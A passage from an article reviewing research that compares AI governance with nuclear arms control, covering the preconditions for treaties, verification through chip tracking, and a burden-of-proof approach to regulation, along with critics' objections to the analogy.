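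The later treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was more successful. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from other countries. The United States and China have no comparable shared interest in AI yet. Waiting for a similar moment would be dangerous, because the superpowers reached that point by building enormous arsenals.

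It is also hard to check that a rival has stopped. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, which is radioactive and hard to produce. For AI, some researchers propose tracking advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. But chips give off no radiation, and once a company has trained a model, a thief can copy it as a file. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in the review, thinks verification could become manageable if governments develop the methods early. According to *The Closing Window*, a government needs much the same monitoring to slow AI as to halt it, so it could build the system before deciding how far to go.

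The research on power plants reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It adopts the principle that developers must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, so the burden of proof falls on them, as it does in drug law. To apply this principle to AI, regulators would first need a way to measure those risks.

Critics object that AI is unlike nuclear technology because it has many ordinary uses, private companies lead the work and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two differ, since it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is true, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, almost any episode can seem to teach something, which makes the comparison very hard to fault. A more basic limit, acknowledged in the reviewed studies, is that there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can find out what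 would have happened if the governments of 1946 had agreed.
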